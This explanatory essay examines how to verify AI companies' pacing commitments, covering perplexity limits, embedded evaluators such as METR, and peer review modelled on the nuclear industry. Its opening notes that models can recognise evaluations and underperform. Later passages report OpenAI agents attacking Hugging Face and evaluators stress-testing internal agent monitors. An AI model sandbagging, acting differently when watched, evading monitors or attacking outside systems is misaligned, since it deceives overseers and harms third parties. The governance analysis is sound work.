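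Companies normally want their models to do well in tests, but a company whose model is close to a threshold benefits from a low score. It could give the model poor instructions, too little time or no tools, or train it to fail on the tasks that count. The model might also underperform without the company intending it. Rost noted that recent models can recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. An inspector would have to judge whether the company had made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities.

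### Perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure that doesn't depend on choosing the right tasks. It is called perplexity, and it measures how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the correct tokens in a three-token text had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product would be 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, which is the model's (geometric) average probability for a correct token. Perplexity is 1 divided by this average, so here it is 4, the same as if the model had split its probability equally between four tokens each time. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

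Researchers usually report the logarithm. For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p.

This is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Lower is better.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure. He also published figures showing how well the company's own models predicted code from its internal codebase. The percentages below are the average probabilities those figures imply, assuming they use natural logarithms.

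| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki favours the measure because ordinary tests soon become too easy, while progress in pretraining is likely to remain informative no matter how much of the research AI does. He thinks that AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring probably won't keep up. Developers would therefore agree not to pass a certain limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example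 is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

A neutral body could keep a secret test text, run each company's model on it in a secure environment and publish a single number for each. Rivals would learn nothing about a company's data or methods, although OpenAI acknowledges that even the number shows competitors more clearly where it stands. No such arrangement exists yet. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's current figures because they come from its internal code.

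Comparing companies is also difficult. Mint's *Explained* says that perplexity can help to compare models when they are tested on the same data and divide text into tokens in the same way. Two models might predict a passage equally well, each with negative log-probabilities that add up to 80. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. That gap is due only to how they divide the text, but it is more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this. Choosing the test text is harder, because a company that trains mainly on code will do better on code.

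Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi finds little difference in OpenAI's figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of that progress. The measure has become more useful since GPT-5.3, when pretraining began to improve again.

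A company that wanted to race under a perplexity limit could stop pretraining just short of it and use the saved compute for later stages. It could also leave the kind of text the test uses out of pretraining and train the model on it afterwards. Pachocki himself says better algorithms can blur the distinction between phases of training, so somebody would have to decide where pretraining ends.

Setting the limit would also be difficult, because developers would not know what abilities it permits. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest achievable score. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would close half the remaining gap, whereas a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 would close only about a quarter. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger leaps in intelligence, and he says he does not know what abilities will appear in the next range.

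Despite these problems, perplexity is probably a better measure of pace than compute, because it reflects gains in pretraining efficiency. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal capacity in a comment quoted by thezvi.

### OpenAI's flexible limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, built on Pachocki's post eight days later. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety techniques grew. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Perplexity, which they call "our closest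 approximation of model IQ", and other evaluations would help define the thresholds.

Altman and Brockman gave a good reason for wanting shared standards. They wrote that OpenAI's pause in September had hurt its competitive position, and that the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards. But they did not say where the first threshold should be. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Pachocki had also not specified what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as calling the limits "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

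Under this proposal a company would have to stop at a numerical threshold, but someone would have to judge when it could continue. Altman and Brockman want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, how well people can monitor what models do, and they accept that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". The proposal is still an improvement on OpenAI's September pause, in which the company decided for itself both when to stop and when to resume.

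Limits that can be revised also undermine the claim that people need to use judgement only once. Anthropic wants annual reviews, Amodei would let an agency extend the waiting period, and OpenAI would raise its limits as confidence grows. Each revision would reopen the argument, and the company nearest the limit would gain most from raising it. The choice of measure also matters commercially. Tech Trenches complains that a newly listed company that raised $81 billion can afford a 60-to-90-day wait much more easily than a smaller developer trying to catch up.

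### Bright lines in accounting

Accountants have long dealt with companies that meet a numerical threshold while defeating its purpose. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, used separate legal entities to keep debts off its balance sheet. By convention, a company could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled it and supplied equity worth at least 3% of its assets. Lenders could supply the rest. An auditor could confirm that the outside stake was large enough without asking whether Enron still bore most of the risk.

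Enron also broke the rule. In November 2001 it admitted that one entity, Chewco, had lacked the required outside equity, and it corrected its accounts back to 1997. This gives some support to bright lines, because once investigators examined the financing, Enron could not argue that it had met the 3% requirement. If the rule had required "substantial" outside equity, the company could have kept defending its interpretation.

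In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis (2011) ran two experiments on how the precision of an accounting standard affects financial reporting. Experienced financial executives decided how to report a lease. The aggressive choice was to treat it as an ordinary rental, which kept the debt off the balance sheet. Some executives applied a standard with numerical cut-offs, and others applied a less precise one. The researchers also varied the strength of the company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its accounts.

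The executives who applied the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively. A strong audit committee restrained those who applied the precise standard but seemed to make no difference to the others. One likely explanation is that a cut-off protects executives who stay just within it. Without one, they have to worry that a regulator or court will later reject their decision.

The experiment is good evidence against the assumption that precise rules always produce more cautious behaviour. It supports vague standards that an outsider enforces, since American finance executives know that regulators and courts can challenge their accounts. It is weaker evidence for the pacing promises of 2026, which companies apply to themselves with no adjudicator.

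### Quiet erosion

Supporters of measurable limits can also reply that a company could loosen its own meaning of "adequate" without anyone noticing. If Congress sets a 90-day wait and later cuts it to 60, everyone can see the change. The lease experiments tested single decisions, so they cannot show whether vague standards weaken over several years of competition.

Requiring companies to explain themselves in writing is only a partial remedy. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a qualitative risk report that would be hard for a company to game. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with SB 53, a California AI law, alongside the safety framework it actually follows.

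On the other hand, a numerical limit set too early may be wrong. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended companies' early safety commitments even though they were often vague and poorly justified. He saw them as first versions that companies could try out and improve, and thought rigorous ones could take decades to develop. He suggested that critics pay more attention to how often companies revise their commitments and whether they eventually resolve the open questions. Outsiders can track this only if companies publish each revision and the reasons for it.

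Measurable limits can also loosen unnoticed. A compute cap of 10^25 FLOP allows more capable models as training methods improve, and a perplexity limit does the same as companies find better ways to train models after pretraining. The numbers stay the same, so rivals who monitor only the numbers will see full compliance. Somebody has to examine the research itself to notice the change.

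## The case for independent evaluators inside each company

Embedded evaluators would be well placed to examine that research. Their supporters argue that a qualitative promise is a promise to make a decision properly, as when Anthropic says it will extend its delay unless it is "satisfied" with its safety work. Whether a company keeps such a promise depends on what its managers knew at the time and which warnings they ignored. An evaluator who read the same test results and heard the same arguments could at least judge whether a reasonable person would have been satisfied.

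Supporters of independent evaluators argue that judgement is unavoidable, so someone who gains nothing from the decision should make it. Evaluators who worked alongside the researchers would also probably hear about ways around measurable limits, such as a more efficient training method that keeps a company under its compute cap.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how this could work. The evaluators would usually work in the company's offices, with access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. The paper is mainly about risks from the AI that developers use internally, but an appendix adds that evaluators could verify future pacing commitments, such as limits on training compute or on using AI to speed up AI development. Such commitments may impose very specific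 technical constraints, so evaluators would need access to the internal records and to the staff who apply the constraints.

### Compliance reviews and model tests

Most outside evaluation of frontier AI has consisted of model tests. The developer lets an evaluator use a model over the internet, and the evaluator gives it tasks and records how it performs. In a compliance review, the reviewer checks whether a company follows its stated policy, such as its safety framework, the published document listing the risks it tests for and the safeguards it will apply.

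Suppose a company's framework says it will not use a new model internally until the model is adequately protected against theft. Tests can show how good the model is at hacking, but a compliance review has to establish when staff began using it, what protection was in place that day, who decided the protection was adequate, and on what evidence. The model could pass every test even if the company had skipped a required step, and an alarming result need not mean a breach if the company then added the safeguards its policy required.

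A compliance review relies much more than a model test on what people say, because a second evaluator can repeat a test but not a meeting. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, examines such reviews. Charnock and colleagues cite it for the warning that employees may withhold or alter information for psychological, organisational or legal reasons. It also supports the more hopeful point that employees may tell on-site reviewers about concerns they have never raised with management.

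Illinois's SB 315 will soon require large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules, which include publishing a safety framework. But an annual audit would be of little use for a promise that lasts 14 days.

### From access to escalation

Charnock and colleagues set out seven design questions, on scope, information, duration, timing, terms, disclosure and escalation. They recommend that evaluators cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of models. They describe pacing commitments as a "high-priority" extension, so a company could meet the recommended minimum without letting evaluators check its pacing commitments.

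Before the review began, the company and the evaluators would agree on what evaluators may see, how they handle secrets, which conflicts of interest they must disclose, and how they are legally protected when testing in good faith. To protect its secrets, the company could issue its own laptops, restrict copies and require evaluators to wait before joining a competitor. It would grant requests for further information unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with the evaluators.

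Evaluators would then gather evidence from the company's systems, staff and documents, and compare the three. To check a decision that safeguards were adequate, they could read the minutes, ask the engineers privately whether anyone had objected, and test the safeguards themselves. Staff might respond by censoring themselves or moving sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see. The company can also tidy up documents more easily if it knows when the evaluators are coming, which is one reason food and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits.

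Charnock and colleagues prefer that evaluators stay at the company continuously instead of visiting for separate reviews. If each review needs the developer's agreement, the developer can wait until it expects a good result. If certain events trigger a review, evaluators depend on the developer to report those events. And if evaluators come every three months, a 14-day waiting period could begin and end between two visits. But evaluators who stay for a long time may grow close to the people they review, so others from their organisation who do not work at the company could check the findings from time to time.

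The company would see a draft before publication. It could correct factual errors and redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Drafts can also influence the company. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated changes to the report, with an appendix setting out how the two versions differ. It promised a further update if the final changes affected its opinions.

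Detailed public reports would follow at least quarterly, covering the evidence, its limitations and any recommendations the company had not yet acted on. The company would publish its own response, including its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Companies would more easily accept a bare statement that a review had taken place, but Charnock and colleagues warn that it could create a false sense of security. Some companies might also want a clause allowing them to block publication. That could persuade more of them to take part, but it would also let them hide the adverse findings that rivals most need to know about.

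Findings would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body and, in exceptional cases, eventually to a government. The paper does not settle what should trigger each step. The evaluators would have no power to stop a training run. If Anthropic decided in January that it was satisfied but its evaluators disagreed, their next quarterly report might appear weeks after training had started. Anthropic could avoid this by asking for the evaluators' written opinion before deciding.

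### The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and the company fixed one within 24 hours of learning of it. The pilot depended on the company's goodwill. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused.

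The second pilot took place at OpenAI in July and August, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days on site investigating how the agents had behaved. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Because there was so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

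On 22 October METR reported a third exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and again found new weaknesses.

These results are good evidence that outsiders with access can find problems the company has missed, since tiny teams did so at both companies. They are less informative about judgement-based commitments. An attempt to get past a monitoring system has a fairly clear result, because the system either catches the agent or does not. Deciding whether managers were entitled to call their safeguards adequate is harder, and none of the three exercises involved making that judgement.

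### Anthropic's October terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, though it can require redactions in narrow categories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

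Anthropic's system for independent evaluators has three tiers, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier have more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

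The published terms are considerably better than those of the summer's investigation at OpenAI, and they followed some hard bargaining. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing their trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The report mentions no similar change at OpenAI, although Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

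The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter most for pacing promises, because an engineer who thinks managers rushed the safety work is unlikely to say so in front of them.

### What METR found about Anthropic's pace

METR's most relevant work on pacing appeared on 5 November. It examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, under terms older and weaker than those for the embedded evaluators, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project began well before the embedded evaluators and is separate from them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called it a good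 illustration of why evaluators are useful.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, which it called very uncertain, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

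Anthropic had already published lower figures in its system cards, the documents that describe how it tested a model. They look like a contradiction, but the estimates cover different things:

| Estimated speed-up | Whose estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Anthropic, in the Opus 5.5 system card (September) | Its progress at that date |
| 1.7 times | Anthropic, in the Haiku 5.5 system card | Its progress, without the newest unreleased models |
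| 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, with those models included |
| About 2 times (perhaps 1.3 to 3) | METR | Its overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks |
| About 12 times | Anthropic staff, in informal polls | Their own productivity with the best internal model |

The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from the newer models, as thezvi also explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The two figures are statistically compatible, since 1.7 is well within METR's interval. The staff polls measure something else, because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence about the company as a whole.

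A company's choice of which models to count could determine whether it has crossed a threshold. If it had promised to act once its pace doubled, it could cite the 1.7 figure and truthfully say it had not reached that point. A reviewer who included unreleased models and weighed the other evidence could honestly conclude that it probably had. Anthropic's safety framework contains a similar judgement. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the company has already crossed the framework's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

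METR qualified its estimate. The benchmarks use tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more research could speed up progress further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's staff disagreed on some points.

None of this showed that Anthropic had broken a promise. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, halfway through METR's review, but Anthropic had not committed to any rate, so METR had no limit to compare the company's measured pace with. The finding is still valuable for pacing because it gives an internal baseline that outsiders could not have calculated from released models.

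Readers have to take much of METR's report on trust. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That argument is reasonable, but it points to a difficulty for pacing, because the evidence that would prove how fast a company is moving may also help its rivals speed up. Showing the full report to a few trusted readers outside the industry would largely avoid this problem. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it.

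### Checking the 14-day wait

An embedded evaluator could help an inspector who has dates and access logs check Anthropic's waiting period. Before the period began, the evaluator would ask Anthropic to specify in writing what triggers it and which work is exempt.

The evaluator would then need the test scores of every new model, released or not. METR had such scores for its November report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that METR identified three unreleased models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. If the wait had been in force then, an evaluator would have had to decide three times in about four months whether a model advanced the frontier. The evaluator could easily compare each model with Anthropic's earlier ones. However, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*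 reports that METR's other researchers cannot see the work of its team at Anthropic. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it would also prevent comparisons with rivals' unreleased models, even if METR had a team at OpenAI too.

During the fortnight, the evaluator would check that capabilities teams had no access to the new model and that no computing time was going to unexplained projects. Exempt work would take longer to check. Suppose safety teams used the model in 2,000 sessions and the evaluator read 100 chosen at random. If 2% of the sessions actually helped develop the next model, the chance of reading at least one of those would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If the evaluator recognised only half of such sessions, the chance of catching at least one would fall to about 63%. If all the benefit to the next model came from a single session, the chance of reading it would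 be 5%.

Working backwards would therefore help too. Once the successor was in training, the evaluator could list the important changes to its code, data and methods, find out which dated from the waiting period, and ask the engineers where those had come from. In the earlier example of the safety engineer, a review of the successor's software would show that the work on day five had also helped the next model. The evaluator would still have to decide whether that was a breach, but would know how large the benefit had been.

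Part of this evidence concerns improvements to a new model's architecture, which METR's team cannot routinely see under the October terms. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though the company says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. Checking the waiting period would be a good reason for METR to ask for those details.

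Benchmarks alone would not show whether Anthropic had kept its promise. If the wait slowed the company by a tenth, METR's central estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7, well within the margin of error. The evaluator would therefore have to rely on the records and the interviews. In a useful report, the evaluator would answer separately for the dates, the trigger and the exempt work, and write "could not determine" for any question the evidence did not settle.

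### How close to an employee?

Critics, including thezvi writing about both Anthropic and OpenAI, object that the access has never really been employee-like. The record partly supports them. In the summer, OpenAI's investigators could not query the model they were investigating. For the November report, METR got most of the data it asked for, but Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and interviews with around 15 staff excluded particularly sensitive topics. The October terms are an improvement but still exclude architecture.

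Six people could properly check one pacing promise if the company and METR made it part of their task. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and to leave some things unreviewed. He is probably right about a full audit, but checking one pacing promise is a much smaller job.

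Anthropic, like Charnock and colleagues, compares the evaluators to employees who assess risks. Those employees may write the memo on whether the safeguards are ready, but executives decide when pretraining begins, and may do so partly for reasons that never appear in the memo, such as a competitor's launch date. To judge whether Anthropic was "satisfied" in January, an evaluator would need to attend the meeting where executives made the decision, or at least read the minutes and question the people who were there. Charnock and colleagues list key meetings, board minutes and decision records among the possible sources. A pacing agreement should name them, because giving evaluators the same access as a risk assessor does not guarantee that they will see these sources.

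Better access for evaluators would not by itself let rivals check their conclusions. The evaluators saw a great deal, but the public version of the November report left out most of the reasons for their conclusions. In contract theory's terms, embedding evaluators makes compliance observable to them, but publication has to make it verifiable to other parties. If METR reported that Anthropic had started training too early, and Anthropic redacted the supporting evidence as commercially sensitive, OpenAI would have to decide whether to believe METR without seeing it.

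A rival would have some basis for trusting METR's review of Anthropic. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *Featured Research* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot risk assessments, so most of Anthropic's main rivals know how METR works. But CNA notes that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A rival could reasonably want to help appoint the reviewer.

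## The case for peer review by an industry body

An industry body would give rival developers a say in how compliance is judged. Each developer would help write the standards and choose the reviewers, and would accept the same review of its own work. Supporters argue that very few people can tell whether a frontier model's safeguards are adequate, and that most of them work for one of the companies. An engineer who runs containment tests at Google would soon notice if the tests at Anthropic were superficial.

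Rivals also have a reason to be strict. If one developer's model caused a disaster, legislators would be unlikely to restrict only that developer, so a company that had kept all its promises could suffer for another's carelessness. The American nuclear industry was in this position in 1979, and its response is probably the best evidence that competent peers can review one another against qualitative standards.

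### How nuclear operators review one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran other reactors feared that a second accident anywhere would put them all out of business, and in December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American operator joined. Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared risk.

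INPO starts from written objectives that describe excellent practice instead of setting minimum figures. One objective from the 1980s was for operators to run the plant safely and reliably, which is about as open to interpretation as "adequate safeguards". A team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other operators then spends about two weeks at the plant, watching shifts at work, inspecting equipment and questioning staff. The team groups its observations under the objectives, drafts findings and recommendations, and presents them to the chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

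INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak openly, but chief executives still see how their plants compare. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed them every plant's rating, so the head of a poorly run plant had to face colleagues who knew what its rating meant.

American reactors became much more reliable, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO very likely deserves some of the credit, but it is impossible to say how much, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because the government's safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also became stricter after Three Mile Island.

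### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, shows how far peer pressure could go without the regulator. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a letter to a board committee at its operator, Philadelphia Electric. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO found declining performance and raised concerns about standards and accountability with top management |
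| December 1985 | INPO gave the plant a 5, its lowest rating |
| October 1986 | INPO found some improvement and raised the rating to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift |
| September 1987 | INPO lowered the rating to 5 again |

INPO recognised the problem early. After the 1984 visit, its evaluators described a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers and supervisors to confront poor performance. INPO left subjective comments out of its evaluation reports, so the evaluators gave this assessment to the chief executive separately, and INPO's most useful judgement was missing from the official record. A year later Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". By then the evaluators had listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by the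 campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

The company's managers resisted the diagnosis. In September 1987 the chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consultant had traced the problems to the plant, not to head office. The next day the consultancy's president told Pate the opposite, and said he had made this clear to the company weeks earlier. At an exit meeting that October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

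INPO's visits also missed the worst of the behaviour. In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers complained to management without success, then went to the NRC. People interviewed in the company's later investigation alleged video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Pate thought the operators' resentment of the engineers had probably made their conduct worse. Even so, the engineers were there on every shift and learned what annual peer visits had missed, which is a good argument for adding embedded evaluators to any system of peer review.

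INPO became much more forceful after the shutdown. The company at first refused to let it see the investigation files, but allowed one of Pate's managers to read them after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an "inherent right" to the facts. Pate then told the board that the affair was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and that nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. He asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, and the chief executive left soon afterwards. The NRC later imposed a fine, which it described as the largest ever for a utility licensee (NRC, 1988).

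More than two years of private warnings had achieved little before the NRC closed Peach Bottom. The insurer had been entitled to INPO's evaluations since November 1984, but its knowledge of the problems had not led to a shutdown either. Rees saw the regulator's power as essential to INPO's authority, and the events at Peach Bottom support his view.

Peers can also overlook a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO's evaluators and the NRC's inspectors had both missed the damage.

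### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried something similar with weaker oversight. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as process safety and pollution prevention. In the early years they assessed their own progress, and the association, unlike INPO, did not send teams into their plants.

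In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme made members pollute less. They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They judged performance by the toxic emissions that plants must report under federal law, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for plant size and line of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing the work.

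Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found a harsher result when they studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Because companies choose whether to join, which could make a simple comparison misleading, they corrected for that choice statistically. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants of non-members. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase put members roughly three and a half years behind those equivalent plants.

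However, the same researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2005 and estimated that membership in Responsible Care cut accidents by about 69%, or three a year for every 100 plants. One plausible explanation is that a company suffers heavy losses from an explosion at its own plant, while its pollution mostly harms its neighbours. Responsible Care may have helped companies do what was already in their interest without getting them to do anything else.

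If the same is true of AI, an industry body would do better with security than with pace. A developer loses a great deal if its agents attack another company or someone steals its model, so it would welcome a competitor's advice on preventing either. But a developer that breaks a promise to slow down gains an advantage, while everyone else shares the risk.

From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from outside auditors. Neither pollution study covers the years after that, so they are evidence against self-assessment but not against peer review with audits. The certificates mainly cover management systems, and a company can manage these well and still emit more than its competitors. A pacing audit could fail in the same way if the auditors confirmed that Anthropic had a procedure for deciding whether it was "satisfied" but didn't check whether it should have been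 satisfied.

### What AI developers have set up

The industry's existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on safety practices, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It does not inspect or rate its members, which are the INPO functions that matter most here.

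Outside the Forum, rival developers have tried something closer to peer review. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own alignment tests on each other's released models. In September 2026 Musk proposed that competing companies test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary. Such tests would draw on rivals' expertise and show how a model behaves, but they would not show whether its developer had taken enough time over its safeguards.

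OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may create a more ambitious body, the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

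The companies had first wanted to work with the government. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

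SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made. This last task matters most for pacing, because a common definition of "adequate" would stop each company from using its own. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself or who would have to join, and they did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments. 李 also reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was doubtful, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another institution.

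*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. The reported plans for SAFA include nothing equivalent, so the comparison makes SAFA look stronger than those plans suggest.

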